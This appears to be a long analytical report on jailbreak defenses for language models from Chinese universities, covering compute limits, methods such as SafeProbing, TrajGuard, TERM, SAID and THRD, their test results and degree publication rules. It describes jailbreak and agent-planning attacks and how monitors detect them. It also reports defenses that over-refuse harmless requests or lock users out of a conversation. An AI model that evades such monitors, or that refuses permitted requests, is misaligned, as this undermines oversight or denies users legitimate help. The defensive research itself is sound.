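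3. It adjusts those connections so that the model refuses and its hidden states move toward those of safe answers. It also trains the model on ordinary text to protect its other abilities.

Varying existing prompts takes far less computation than searching for new ones. The researchers also replaced an established method of tracing connections with a rough approximation, because the original would have made training require too much computation. They don't report their hardware or training time, but they too used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

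On a test set of about 70,000 jailbreak prompts, JPU reduced Llama 2's attack success rate from 21.2% to 4.4%. Llama 3's rate fell less, from 16.4% to 12.2%. The test favored JPU because five of the six jailbreak methods tested had also contributed to the training data, and the test and training data used the same small set of harmful questions.

Safe Unlearning did much worse in the JPU researchers' comparison than in the Tsinghua tests, lowering Llama 3's attack success rate only to 15.7%. It also caused far less over-refusal, at 5.4%. The two groups used different versions of Llama 3 and different jailbreaks, and they may have trained the defense to different degrees. But both papers show that a Chinese university can train a defense on a small model.

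### Computing power in university labs

The hardware in the Tsinghua papers is ordinary by international standards. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. Respondents could typically use one to eight graphics chips, commonly four, for days at a time. Only 10% had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest data-center chip, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Between 70% and 80% used their chips for tasks such as fine-tuning and training small models.

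The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may not be representative, and its main results don't separate Chinese respondents from others. But it does show large differences between institutions. One professor at an American liberal arts college had a single desktop computer with four gaming-grade chips, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes similar conditions at American universities. Lab members share a mix of older and newer chips and often face long delays. They commonly fine-tune smaller models on individual computers. Some researchers get access to larger clusters through internships and joint projects with companies such as Google and Meta.

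By these standards, the Tsinghua group was not short of computing power. It had twice as many chips for goal prioritization as the Florida group had for its comparison of defenses. It also applied Safe Unlearning to a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training that model takes about 512 gigabytes of memory, which exceeds the combined capacity of six A100s. The group must have either had access to more chips than the three it used for the main experiments or moved part of the work to ordinary memory, which would have made the run much slower.

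Tsinghua is one of China's richest universities, so a provincial university may have much less money. One researcher on the goal prioritization paper also worked at Huawei's research lab, although the paper does not specify who supplied the chips. The group acknowledged several state research grants, but this does not show how much computing power the grants paid for.

The US government restricted exports of the A100 to China in 2022, but Tsinghua researchers were still using A100s in later experiments. The restriction applies to new sales, so universities can still use chips they already own or can rent within China. It does make it harder to add or replace chips, so its effect on universities may grow over time.

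Chinese companies have felt these limits more directly. After a visit to Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that people in the industry considered Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the best international chips, and one person called them "less than H100". Companies still rely largely on Nvidia hardware outside China to train their most advanced models. A chip somewhat slower than an H100 could be adequate for a university fine-tuning a small model, since the Tsinghua group managed with A100s.

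Adapting software to domestic chips may be a bigger obstacle than the chips' speed. Graylin writes that Chinese AI companies spend considerable engineering time on it. A student could spend weeks adapting training code to an unfamiliar chip for a job that takes a few hours. Sending prompts to a model that someone else is already running avoids that work.

Local governments also provide computing resources to AI companies, but Graylin describes these as limited. It is unclear how much of this reaches university researchers. Without figures on Chinese labs' hardware, one can't tell whether they have less computing power on average than Western labs. The papers do show that several Chinese labs have enough to train defenses for small models.

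### Small models and frontier models

Training a safeguard into one of the largest models takes far more computation. Training a model with 700 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens involves 100 times the parameters and 1,000 times the tokens of the 45-minute example, so it takes 100,000 times as much computation. At half of peak speed, it would take about 75,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $140,000. A group with four A100s would need more than two years.

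With ten attack steps per example, the cost would rise to about $1.5 million. Training all the weights in the usual way would take about 140 A100s just to hold the model and the values that training stores for each weight. Many universities couldn't connect that many chips. In Khandelwal's survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster did not let them run one job across several machines.

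A lab can avoid this problem, for example, by fine-tuning a small classifier to screen a much larger model's answers, as Anthropic does, although Anthropic's version also depended on paid testers and live traffic. University researchers can therefore study the principle of a trained safeguard with little computing power, but they would struggle to show that it works at the scale of a commercial product.

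### Computing power as a cause

Scarce computing power explains fairly well why universities leave the training of frontier models to companies, and it helps explain what kind of trained defenses they develop. The Chinese methods described here use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and they save computation by using small training sets, taking shortcuts to find attacks, or changing only part of the model. Researchers in Florida or Pennsylvania would have the same reasons to work this way.

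Limited computing power is a much weaker explanation for why a group would avoid training altogether. The Tsinghua researchers already had a prompt that reduced the attack success rate on ChatGPT to 3.6%, but they also trained a version of the same defense and then developed another that required training. They would hardly have done either if $119 of computing had been a serious obstacle. Scarcity also doesn't explain a difference between China and the West, because the tally shows almost none. Training was used in 38% of the defenses from Chinese universities and 40% of those from Western ones.

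Researchers often mention limits on testing rather than on training. In the Safe Unlearning paper, Zhang and colleagues cite "limited resources" as their reason for not testing more jailbreaks and models. This problem affects training-free defenses just as much, because testing them convincingly requires running the same attacks. A lab with few chips may therefore test either kind of defense less thoroughly.

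The East China Normal University group gives a different reason: the difficulty of collecting training data, which more chips would not solve. After LATPC, the group developed a defense for educational chatbots that acts while the model is in use. In *Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that student records and exam results are private, which makes it hard to build the large training sets that many defenses need.

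Researchers who have almost no computing power, or who have to share it, could still choose a training-free defense for that reason. Some researchers surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues waited two or three days for chips, and longer before conference deadlines. With waits like these, a two-hour training run might not finish until the end of the week, while a researcher with access to a chat service could test a new prompt the same afternoon.

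## Defenses that act while the model generates

Defenses that work during generation need a model's token probabilities or hidden states, so academics usually build them on open-weight models, which they could also fine-tune. If they still avoid training, their reason must be something other than lack of access to the weights.

Several recent defenses of this kind come from China. SafeProbing is from Northeastern University in Shenyang, and TERM is from Nanjing University, with one co-author at Microsoft. TrajGuard isn't university research, but it shows clearly how to track hidden states.

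The defenses SAID and THRD also rely on the model's own judgment, but they check text before or between answers. Five of SAID's six authors are at the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology, and the sixth is at Sun Yat-sen University. THRD comes from Beijing Language and Culture University.

### Testing for a disclaimer

Jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after giving harmful help. SafeProbing, the defense in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, turns this habit into a test. At a random 20% of the tokens in an answer, it temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The user never sees the added words. The measure is

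L = −(1/n) · Σ log P(d_i | request, answer so far, "Note that this is", d_1, ..., d_(i−1))

where d_1 to d_n are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". L is low when the model considers the phrase a natural continuation. If L falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, the system stops the answer and shows a fixed refusal.

The defense stops far more attacks when it checks the answer during generation than when it checks only at the end. In one harmful answer, L was 4.37 after a bland introduction, fell to 0.16 once the harmful details appeared, and rose to 5.29 after a closing remark about prevention. A single check at the end would have missed the harmful details. In the researchers' tests on Qwen2.5, three kinds of jailbreak together succeeded 82% of the time without a defense. Checking only the finished answer reduced the success rate to 59%, while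 checking at 5% of the tokens reduced it to 11% and checking at 20% reduced it to 7%.

The main version of SafeProbing is not training-free. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 1,000 examples to give the disclaimer a high probability after harmful text and a low one after harmless text. The copy only computes L, while the original model writes the answer, so the fine-tuning can't make the answers worse. The researchers also tested the method without fine-tuning, on the same three kinds of jailbreak and with the same cut-off of 2.0.

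| Model | Version of SafeProbing | Attack success | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Untrained | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Untrained | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 2.2% | 4.4% |

Few papers compare the same defense with and without training so directly. The training-free version provided most of the protection, but fine-tuning stopped more than four fifths of the jailbreaks that still worked on Mistral. It also reduced over-refusal on both models.

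In the full test, which applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 520 harmful requests, the fine-tuned version lowered attack success from 69% to 4.9% on Qwen2.5 and from 88% to 1.8% on Mistral. It added about 2.6 seconds, or 48%, to the average answer from Qwen2.5. Checking at only 5% of the tokens reduced the added time to 12%. The defense was less reliable on some other models, with one kind of jailbreak still succeeding 25% of the time on Llama 3.1, 31% on Qwen3 and 39% on GLM-4.

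### Scoring a window of hidden states

Other defenses look for signs of harm in the hidden states themselves. A common approach is to describe two regions in the space of hidden states, one typical of harmless text and one of harmful text, and to measure how far each new token lies from both. The score for token i is

r_i = d_harmless(h_i) − d_harmful(h_i)

where h_i is the hidden state and each d is a distance to the center of a region. A positive score means that the hidden state is closer to the harmful region. Because single tokens are noisy, the defense averages the last w scores:

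s_t = (r_t + r_(t−1) + ... + r_(t−w+1)) ÷ w

The defense acts when s_t stays at or above a threshold γ for m tokens in a row. Suppose w is 3, γ is 1 and m is 2.

| Token | Distance to harmless region | Distance to harmful region | Score | Average of last three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
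| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.67 |

Token 3 looks harmful on its own, but the average stays low, so the defense does not act. The average passes the threshold at token 7, and the defense acts at token 8. Averaging over more tokens causes fewer false alarms but lets more text through before the defense reacts. Anthropic's linear probes average their scores over 16 tokens to reduce false alarms.

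TrajGuard follows this scheme with w = 8 and m = 3. Liu and colleagues monitor eight layers of the model, which they select with a separate set of jailbreaks. They compress each hidden state to 64 numbers before measuring distances, drop outliers from the window and average across the layers. They then smooth the result again:

p_t = 0.2 · s_t + 0.8 · p_(t−1)

They set the threshold so that 99.5% of scores on harmless text fall below it. When a score crosses the threshold, the method pauses the answer and prompts the same model to judge the request and the partial answer as safe or unsafe. If the model judges them unsafe, the answer ends there. Otherwise, the score resets to zero and the model continues.

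The prompted judge accounts for much of TrajGuard's accuracy. Without it, false alarms on harmless requests rose by 18.4 percentage points over the undefended model, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. Liu and colleagues also tried calling the judge every 40 tokens without tracking hidden states, which produced no more false alarms than the full system but added about four times as much delay. Tracking hidden states therefore mainly saves time by indicating when to call the judge.

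Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard with 12 kinds of jailbreak, applied to 100 harmful requests on four open-weight models. Average attack success fell from 52% to 2% on Llama 2, from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1, from 75% to 10% on Mistral and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna. On Vicuna, TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token and raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions by 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%.

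TrajGuard stopped the answer after about 18 to 33 tokens for most kinds of jailbreak, but after 86 for one. A user watching the answer appear could read those tokens before it stopped. The tests also kept answers to around 128 tokens, so they give little information about answers that become harmful much later.

Training also improved TrajGuard. When Liu and colleagues replaced its prompted judge with a version of Qwen3Guard fine-tuned on the two hardest kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate for one of the two kinds fell from 10–19% to 4–10%, depending on the model.

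### Changing hidden states without a fixed direction

TERM changes the hidden states instead of stopping the answer. It monitors attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current step. *TERM* measures how widely a layer spreads its attention during the answer and compares this with the spread while the model was reading the prompt. If the spread stays higher than it was for the prompt, a control value C rises from 0 toward 1. The defense then multiplies the layer's contribution to the most recent hidden states by

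ω = 1 − βC

where β sets the strength and ω can't go below −1. With β = 2, a C of 0.1 leaves 80% of the layer's contribution, while a C of 0.8 reverses it and keeps 60% of its size.

The Nanjing researchers chose this design because the hidden states of different jailbreaks lie in different places and partly overlap with those of harmless requests. A single "harmful" direction may therefore suit some jailbreaks better than others. TERM needs no such direction. It relies on diffuse attention as a warning sign, though the researchers acknowledge that harmless answers can also produce diffuse attention. In tests with seven kinds of jailbreak, TERM blocked an average of 97% of attempts on one of its three main models and 98% on another. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the seven defenses the researchers compared it with.

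### Checking text before and between answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, describe a defense that runs before the final answer. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues at China Telecom.) It has three steps:

1. The model summarizes what the user really wants in one sentence. The system splits requests longer than 500 tokens into parts and summarizes each one.
2. The system puts a short phrase such as "Can I" before each summary and lets the model write up to 100 tokens in reply.
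3. If any reply contains a typical refusal, such as "I cannot", the system refuses the whole request. Otherwise, the model answers the original request.

In the earlier detective novel example, the first step would reduce a long disguised request to a plain question about the murderer's name, which the model already refuses to answer. This approach depends on the model reliably refusing plain requests.

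The choice of phrase has a large effect. On the Guanaco model, "Can I" scored 0.95 out of 1 for refusing harmful requests and 0.99 for answering harmless ones. A longer phrase about a creative writing project scored only 0.21 for refusing harmful requests. Chen and colleagues wrote 16 phrases and chose the best one for each model by testing them on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

They scored harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful) instead of reporting attack success. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average score fell from 4.34 to 1.05 on Vicuna, from 1.55 to 1.03 on Llama 2 and from 4.16 to 1.27 on Guanaco. Time per token rose by 32%, 4% and 24% respectively. Scores for ordinary answers fell by about 2% on Vicuna and Llama 2 and 7% on Guanaco. The harmless prompts used to choose the phrases came from everyday language, so they are an easier test of over-refusal than harmless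 questions with alarming wording.

*THRD* deals with jailbreaks spread over several messages, where no single message may look harmful. Before each answer, the model rates the latest message from 1 to 5 and judges whether the conversation as a whole is becoming unsafe. Under some conditions, it also judges whether its own previous answer could help someone cause harm. The system then computes

F = R + (1 − (R − 1) ÷ 4) · H

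where R is the rating of the latest message and H is a penalty based on the earlier judgments. The history matters most when the latest message looks innocent. A message rated 2 scores 2.0 in a clean conversation, but if H is 3, it scores 4.25. The system adds a further penalty if the score keeps rising from message to message.

Scores up to 2.0 lead to a normal answer, scores up to 3.5 to a more cautious one, and higher scores to a refusal. After one such refusal, the system refuses every later message in the conversation.

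THRD reduced the success of two automated attackers that adapt over several messages. Depending on the attacker and the set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 84–100% to 0.5–4.0% on Qwen2.5, and from 73–92% to 0.2–1.6% on Llama 3. In more than 70% of the attacks by one attacker, THRD first refused at the second message or later, so the conversation history was useful.

THRD adds about 15 seconds per message on Qwen2.5 and 22 seconds on Llama 3. Over-refusal rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, but the researchers measured this with single questions. In a real conversation, one mistaken refusal could lock an honest user out. If each sensitive but harmless question had an independent 2.8% chance of being wrongly refused, a user who asked ten of them would have about a 25% chance of being locked out.

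### How much each defense fits to examples

| Defense | When it acts | What the researchers set using examples | Training-free? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeProbing, fine-tuned | During the answer | Weights of a helper model | No |
| SafeProbing, untrained | During the answer | A cut-off, chosen by inspection | Yes, under the strict definition |
| TrajGuard | During the answer | Layers, regions and threshold | Only under the loose definition |
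| TERM | During the answer | The layer to monitor, chosen for each model | Borderline under the strict definition |
| SAID | Before the answer | One of 16 phrases, chosen for each model | Borderline under the strict definition |
| THRD | Before each answer, with some checks afterward | Prompt wording and cut-offs, chosen by trial | Yes, under the strict definition |

SAID and TERM are borderline because choosing the option that works best on labelled examples is a simple form of fitting. The untrained version of SafeProbing is the only defense in the table that acts while the model answers and clearly meets the strict definition, but its developers prefer the fine-tuned version.

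### Independent tests in Florida

Developers usually choose the models, jailbreaks and competing defenses for their own tests. Mia and colleagues at Florida International University, who had no stake in SafeProbing, compared it with 15 other defenses in September 2026. They applied nine kinds of jailbreak to 50 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 and measured over-refusal and response time on a separate set of questions. The table shows some of their results.

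| Defense | Attack success | Over-refusal | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 seconds |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 seconds |
| JBShield | 3.6% | 87.6% | 11.0 seconds |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 seconds |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% | 6.4% | 14.6 seconds |
| Aligner | 4.2% | 16.4% | 93.5 seconds |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 14.2 seconds |
| Robust Aligned | 6.7% | 100% | 30.9 seconds |

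SafeProbing did very well on this model. The defenses with lower attack success rates all refused far more harmless questions. Self-Reminder's attack success rate, 6.4%, was nearly as low as SafeProbing's, but it refused 22% of the harmless questions. It is unclear which version of SafeProbing the Florida team ran.

SafeProbing slowed Qwen3.5 much more than Llama, raising its average response time from 72 to 141 seconds. The increase on Llama looks small partly because every response included about 8.6 seconds for deciding whether to use a tool. The answering step alone rose from 4.3 to 6.5 seconds, or about 51%, close to the 48% that SafeProbing's developers reported for Qwen2.5.

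In the Florida team's tests, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned refused every harmless question, but this is weak evidence about training in general. Prompt Guard is a classifier that Meta trained, while Robust Aligned removes random parts of the input and checks whether the model still answers. In the SafeProbing researchers' tests, Robust Aligned refused 66% of the same kind of harmless question on Qwen2.5 and 77% on Mistral, so the Florida team's settings may have made it stricter. Their settings may also have affected Prompt Guard, since a classifier that blocks everything is unusable.

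Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and speed into one score, testing security with plain harmful requests instead of jailbreaks. On Qwen3.5, SafeProbing came second and using no defense came third. On Llama 3.1, using no defense came second and SafeProbing roughly tied for third. Recent models already refuse most plain harmful requests, so a defense's delays and extra refusals can outweigh the security it adds.

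Other tests in the same paper involved AI agents, which plan and use tools before they answer. In one test, an attack on the planning stage raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%. A defense that checked the finished answer reduced harmful final answers to zero, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe. These tests did not include SafeProbing. A defense that checks only the final answer, even while the model is writing it, would probably have the same weakness.

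### Why the researchers avoid training

The most common objection to training is the resources it takes. Liu and colleagues mention the data, computing power and deployment work that extra safety models require. *A Training-Free Security Detection Method Based on Hidden State Space Activation*, a Chinese-language journal article from August 2026, describes safety fine-tuning as computationally intensive. Its method still calibrates a "safety direction" in the model's hidden states, so it is training-free only in the loose sense. It is unclear whether a university led that work.

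The THRD researchers add that retraining often makes a model less useful and can't easily cover every path a conversation might take. Poor generalization is another frequent complaint. Chen and colleagues argue that filters and other outside interventions often generalize badly, and the journal article makes a similar point about external filters. This criticism applies to many trained classifiers as much as to fine-tuning the protected model.

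Saving compute is a weaker reason to avoid training than it sounds. SafeProbing used 1,000 training examples of at most 256 tokens each and went through them twice, for at most 512,000 tokens in total. By the earlier formula, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about two and a half minutes on an A100 running at half its peak speed. Even if it took ten times as long, the 25 minutes or so would roughly equal the delay THRD adds over 100 messages, although the two teams used different chips.

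Hardware could still have influenced some of these projects. The THRD team ran its protected models on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in the usual way would take about 128 gigabytes. But the SafeProbing team fine-tuned on a single A6000, which has 48 gigabytes, by using LoRA to save memory. The LATPC researchers also used LoRA.

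Worries about general ability have a better basis, since earlier academic work found that adversarial training could make models worse at ordinary tasks. But defenses that avoid training can also make a model less useful. In THRD's tests, SAGE, another defense that needs no retraining, lowered Qwen2.5's score on school mathematics from 93% to 69% and made Llama 3 refuse 99.6% of harmless but sensitive questions. THRD lowered the mathematics scores by less than one point.

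Training-free defenses do not always transfer easily either. SAID uses the phrase "Can I" on some models and "Teach me how to" on Vicuna. TrajGuard needs new layers, regions and thresholds for each model, and Liu and colleagues expect to recalibrate it for specialized subjects such as medicine. THRD should be easier to transfer because it works entirely through prompts, but its accuracy depends on how well the new model judges conversations.

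These stated reasons are useful evidence of motive, but researchers also write introductions to persuade readers of a paper's value. Researchers with a training-free method will emphasize the drawbacks of training, whether or not those drawbacks led them to the method. SafeProbing's developers, who do fine-tune, emphasize how little data they need and how much the fine-tuning helps. The stated reasons are therefore better evidence of which arguments researchers expect readers and reviewers to accept than of why they began a project.

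## Publication speed and reviewer expectations

University researchers usually have to publish their defenses, and training could make that harder. Training takes time, which matters to doctoral students who need papers to graduate. Reviewers, the researchers who advise a conference on which papers to accept, might also count it against a paper. The time pressure could be worse in China, where many universities require doctoral students to publish. Harvard and Cambridge have no such requirement, according to Sixth Tone's *Tsinghua University Scraps Publication Requirement for PhDs*.

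### What doctoral students must publish

Chinese computer science departments often define a good paper by a list from the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society that sorts journals and conferences into classes A, B and C. In the preface to *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术刊物* (2013), CCF calls the list a recommendation that may not reflect the whole field's opinion. CCF revised the list in 2015 through nominations, expert panels and a secret ballot. Universities have since treated the recommendation more like a rule. Peking University's *北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表*, for example, adopts every class A and B venue for its AI discipline.

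Under Beijing Jiaotong University's *网络空间安全学院研究生申请博士、硕士学位应取得创新成果要求的规定（试行）* (2026), one class A paper is enough for an academic doctorate at the cybersecurity school. A student without one can combine two to four lesser achievements, such as science prizes, competition medals or policy advice that a ministry adopted. Some of these are harder to obtain than a paper. A patent, for example, counts as a high-level achievement only if it has earned at least a million yuan. Every ordinary route requires at least one paper, but students with a major role in a large engineering project can ask experts to assess that work instead.

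The University of Science and Technology of China, where one of Self-Reminder's joint first authors worked, has made its rules for graduate degrees stricter. Under an earlier version, *信息与智能学部研究生学位授予标准*, one class A achievement was enough in computing. The version in force since May 2026, *信息与智能学部研究生学位申请要求*, requires one class A and one class B achievement, three class B achievements, or a longer combination of classes B and C. The university lowers a paper by one class if a conference accepts it only for "Findings", a secondary collection for papers that miss the main program.

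Other universities also require a journal paper. Harbin Institute of Technology's *计算学部关于博士研究生在攻读学位期间取得创新性成果的要求* (2020) requires one in addition to a class A achievement or several lower ones. Most of SAID's developers work at the institute's Shenzhen campus, which may have its own rules. Nankai University's *计算机科学与技术学科博士研究生申请学位应取得的科研论文成果要求* requires three papers, at least one in a journal. Under one option, the student needs five points, and a class A paper earns five, a class B paper three and a class C paper one.

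Harbin Engineering University rewards speed by letting students defend their thesis early if they meet the basic requirements and have two class A papers (*计算机科学与技术学院博士研究生申请学位学术成果要求*, 2021). Under Changchun University of Science and Technology's 2025 rules, quick acceptance is less useful because a paper counts only after a journal or conference publishes it.

Academic staff face pressure to publish too. Sixth Tone reported in 2019 that promotion in China depended largely on papers in high-ranking journals. National reforms since then may have changed this.

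### Where the rules have loosened

In 2020 China's leadership published a plan to stop universities from judging people only by papers, test scores, diplomas and titles. Tsinghua University had already announced in 2019 that doctoral students would no longer need to publish to graduate. Yang (2025), in *教育评价改革需要这样的先行者*, describes how 36 degree committees then rewrote their requirements within three months. No student graduating in 2020 missed a thesis defense for having too few papers. Tsinghua's president at the time, Qiu Yong, argued that a university should not hand its academic judgment to journal editors and reviewers.

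Tsinghua University's *计算机科学与技术系博士研究生培养方案* requires students to submit their research outputs before the final report on their thesis, but a supervisor who considers the work innovative can let a student go ahead without them. The computer science department normally accepts applications to defend a thesis only from the eighth semester, or the tenth for students admitted straight from a bachelor's degree, so publishing quickly does little to help a student graduate sooner.

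Zhu Jian, a former editor of Nanjing University's journal, doubted in 2019 that many universities would follow Tsinghua. He told Sixth Tone that Tsinghua was in a position to ignore rankings, but that other universities depended on them and rankings relied heavily on publications. Some have followed in part. Xiamen University's *厦门大学博士研究生申请学位创新成果认定办法* (2021) makes the thesis the main basis for a degree and treats papers as an important reference. Zhejiang University of Technology's *计算机科学与技术学院、软件学院计算机科学与技术专业博士研究生申请学位学术成果要求* (2019) required papers in all ordinary cases. The university's *浙江工业大学计算机科学与技术学院、软件学院研究生申请学位创新成果要求规定（修订版）* (2025) lets a student apply for a degree without papers if every anonymous reviewer approves the thesis and at least two thirds of them score it 90 or higher.

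A court has also objected to how one university applied its rules. Shanghai University turned away a doctoral student with too few papers without putting the application to its degree committee. A first-instance court ruled that this was unlawful, according to Huanqiu's *清华校长的这席话,刷屏了!*

| University and field | Is one class A conference paper enough? | Other ways to qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing Jiaotong University, cybersecurity | Yes | Two to four lower-class achievements, including a paper |
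| University of Science and Technology of China, computing and AI | No, the student also needs a class B achievement | Three of class B, or a mix of classes B and C |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, computing | No, the student also needs a journal paper | An exception for long-term basic research |
| Nankai University, computer science | No, the student needs three papers in total | An exemption for outstanding work |
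| Zhejiang University of Technology, computing | Yes, if the school puts the conference in its top class | Excellent anonymous reviews of the thesis |
| Tsinghua University, computer science | The student may not need any | The supervisor's approval |

The reforms have gone furthest at a university whose students probably had the least trouble publishing. At other universities, students can often replace some papers with other achievements, but publishing at a leading conference is still the most direct way to earn a degree.

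### How much time training adds

A student can write a safety prompt in the morning and try it on several models by the evening. A trained defense takes longer, by roughly

extra time = time to build the training data + n × (wait for chips + length of one run)

where n is the number of training runs. Safe Unlearning took two hours to train. A project with 100 such runs would spend 200 hours on them, or a little over eight days. Suppose instead that the group waits two days for chips before each run, as some academics do, and needs each result before it can plan the next run. The same 100 runs would then take about seven months.

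Queues also slow many training-free projects. A group that tests a prompt on an open-weight model usually needs the same chips, and most of the Chinese defenses in the tally were tested on such models. Only researchers who send their prompts to a model someone else runs can avoid the wait.

Testing can also take longer than training. SafeProbing's full test needed 3,640 answers from each model, and Qwen2.5 took about eight seconds per answer with the defense switched on. Generating Qwen2.5's answers one at a time would take about eight hours, compared with perhaps 25 minutes for the fine-tuning. Running several requests at once would shorten the test, but the group would have to test the defense whether or not it involved training.

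A training-free method probably saves the most time on data collection. Safe Unlearning checked harmful answers by hand, and the East China Normal University group had trouble getting student records at all. A defense such as Self-Reminder needs no training examples, only the test questions that every defense needs.

Saving a few days will seldom decide which conference a group can submit to. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* puts five of the main AI conferences in class A. Their 2026 deadlines fell in early January (ACL), late January (ICML), early May (NeurIPS), late July (AAAI) and September (ICLR), so a group that missed one had to wait about four months at most for the next. Two hours of training would rarely make a group miss a deadline, but several months of data collection could.

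### Degree rules and the choice of method

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that pressure to publish pushes students toward easier work. Qi Xuemin, a former vice-dean of humanities at Tsinghua, told Yang that doctoral students used to need two or three years to publish two or three papers, which often left one year for the thesis, so most could only choose topics that were easy to handle. Something similar may happen in computer science, but humanities papers take longer to write and publish, and Qi was defending a reform he had helped carry out.

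Easier work also has to be good enough. If a group gives up on a project after one rejection, then

expected time per accepted paper = time per project ÷ chance of acceptance

Three-month projects with a 20% chance of acceptance take an average of 15 months of work per accepted paper. Four-month projects with a 30% chance take about 13, so they are the better choice for a student in a hurry. Groups usually revise and resubmit rejected papers, so a rejection loses less time than this calculation assumes. But under rules that give more credit for class A publications, an extra month of work is still worthwhile if it gets the paper into a better conference.

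A student who cared only about speed would not necessarily choose to work on defenses, because a new attack, a benchmark or a comparison of existing defenses can also be published without training a model. Degree rules might therefore increase the number of Chinese papers on AI safety without making Chinese defenses any more likely to be training-free. That increase alone would lead readers to come across many Chinese papers on training-free defenses.

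Tsinghua dropped its publication requirement before any of the 13 mainland defenses in the tally appeared, so if the requirement discouraged training, Tsinghua's researchers should train more often than those elsewhere. Tsinghua led three of the 13 (again judging partly from background knowledge of the papers): Goal Prioritization, DRO and Safe Unlearning. Two of these three are training-free in the loose sense, compared with six of the ten from other mainland universities. This is a rough test, because three papers are too few to settle much and, as Zhu pointed out, students who want academic jobs still need publications, whatever their university requires.

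The comparison with the West involves more papers. Degree rules differ there, but the tally showed almost no difference in how often Chinese and Western universities avoid training, so there is no visible gap for the rules to explain. The tally is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

The time between a group's papers could provide another clue, if groups consistently took longer to follow up with a trained defense than with a training-free one. Within the same year, the East China Normal University group released both a trained defense, LATPC, and one that acts while the model is in use. Training evidently didn't delay that group for long, but one pair of papers can't establish a pattern.

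Publication speed is a plausible but untested explanation for why researchers choose one method over another. It fits best where a group has little data, long waits for chips and access to a model that someone else runs. Interviews with students about projects they dropped would be more informative than the degree rules, which show that students need papers but not how they choose projects.

### Chinese and Western authors face the same reviewers

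Reviewers could influence which methods researchers choose in any country. If they routinely asked for tests on ten models, for example, a defense that had to be trained separately for each would take a lot of work to publish. But Chinese and Western academics submit to largely the same conferences. According to Ling, mainland China and the United States each contributed about 28% of the papers at ICLR 2026, when credit is split among institutions.

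They also largely share reviewers. AAAI expanded its program committee to more than 28,000 people for its 2026 conference, nearly three times as many as the year before. Well over half must have been new, and so many people are unlikely to share one opinion about training. Leading AI conferences also normally hide authors' names from reviewers, so a reviewer who disliked trained defenses could not easily penalize only Chinese authors. However, an early version posted online can reveal who wrote a paper.

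Reviewers' likely requests also would not all favor the same kind of defense. The table lists five requests a careful reviewer might make, with their probable effects based on the defenses described so far.

| Possible request | For a training-free defense | For a trained defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test more models | Easy for a prompt, harder for TrajGuard, which needs new settings for each model | Often means another training run for each model |
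| Test closed models | Possible for prompts and checks on finished answers, impossible for methods that need hidden states | Possible with a separate model such as Aligner |
| Reduce the delay | Hard for THRD and other methods that call the model again | Easy if only the protected model's weights change |
| Try attacks aimed at the defense | More testing | More testing, and perhaps more training |
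| Show that general abilities survive | Sometimes hard: Llama 3.1 lost 33 percentage points in school mathematics with Self-Reminder | Sometimes hard if the protected model's weights change |

Reviewers would favor prompts if they cared most about closed models, and might favor fine-tuning if they cared most about delay. They may also find a short prompt too simple to count as a new contribution. That would push authors toward more elaborate methods, though not necessarily trained ones, and might help explain why some training-free defenses add formulas, several agents or hidden-state measurements to a simple check.

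Acceptance records provide a partial check on this. Again from background knowledge, at least three of the five trained defenses from mainland universities (60%) appeared at conferences now in class A: Safe RLHF at ICLR, and Aligner and IBProtector at NeurIPS. So did at least five of the eight loosely training-free ones (63%): RAIN at ICLR, DRO at ICML, PAT at NeurIPS, Goal Prioritization at ACL and JBShield at USENIX Security. Reviewers at these conferences clearly accept both kinds.

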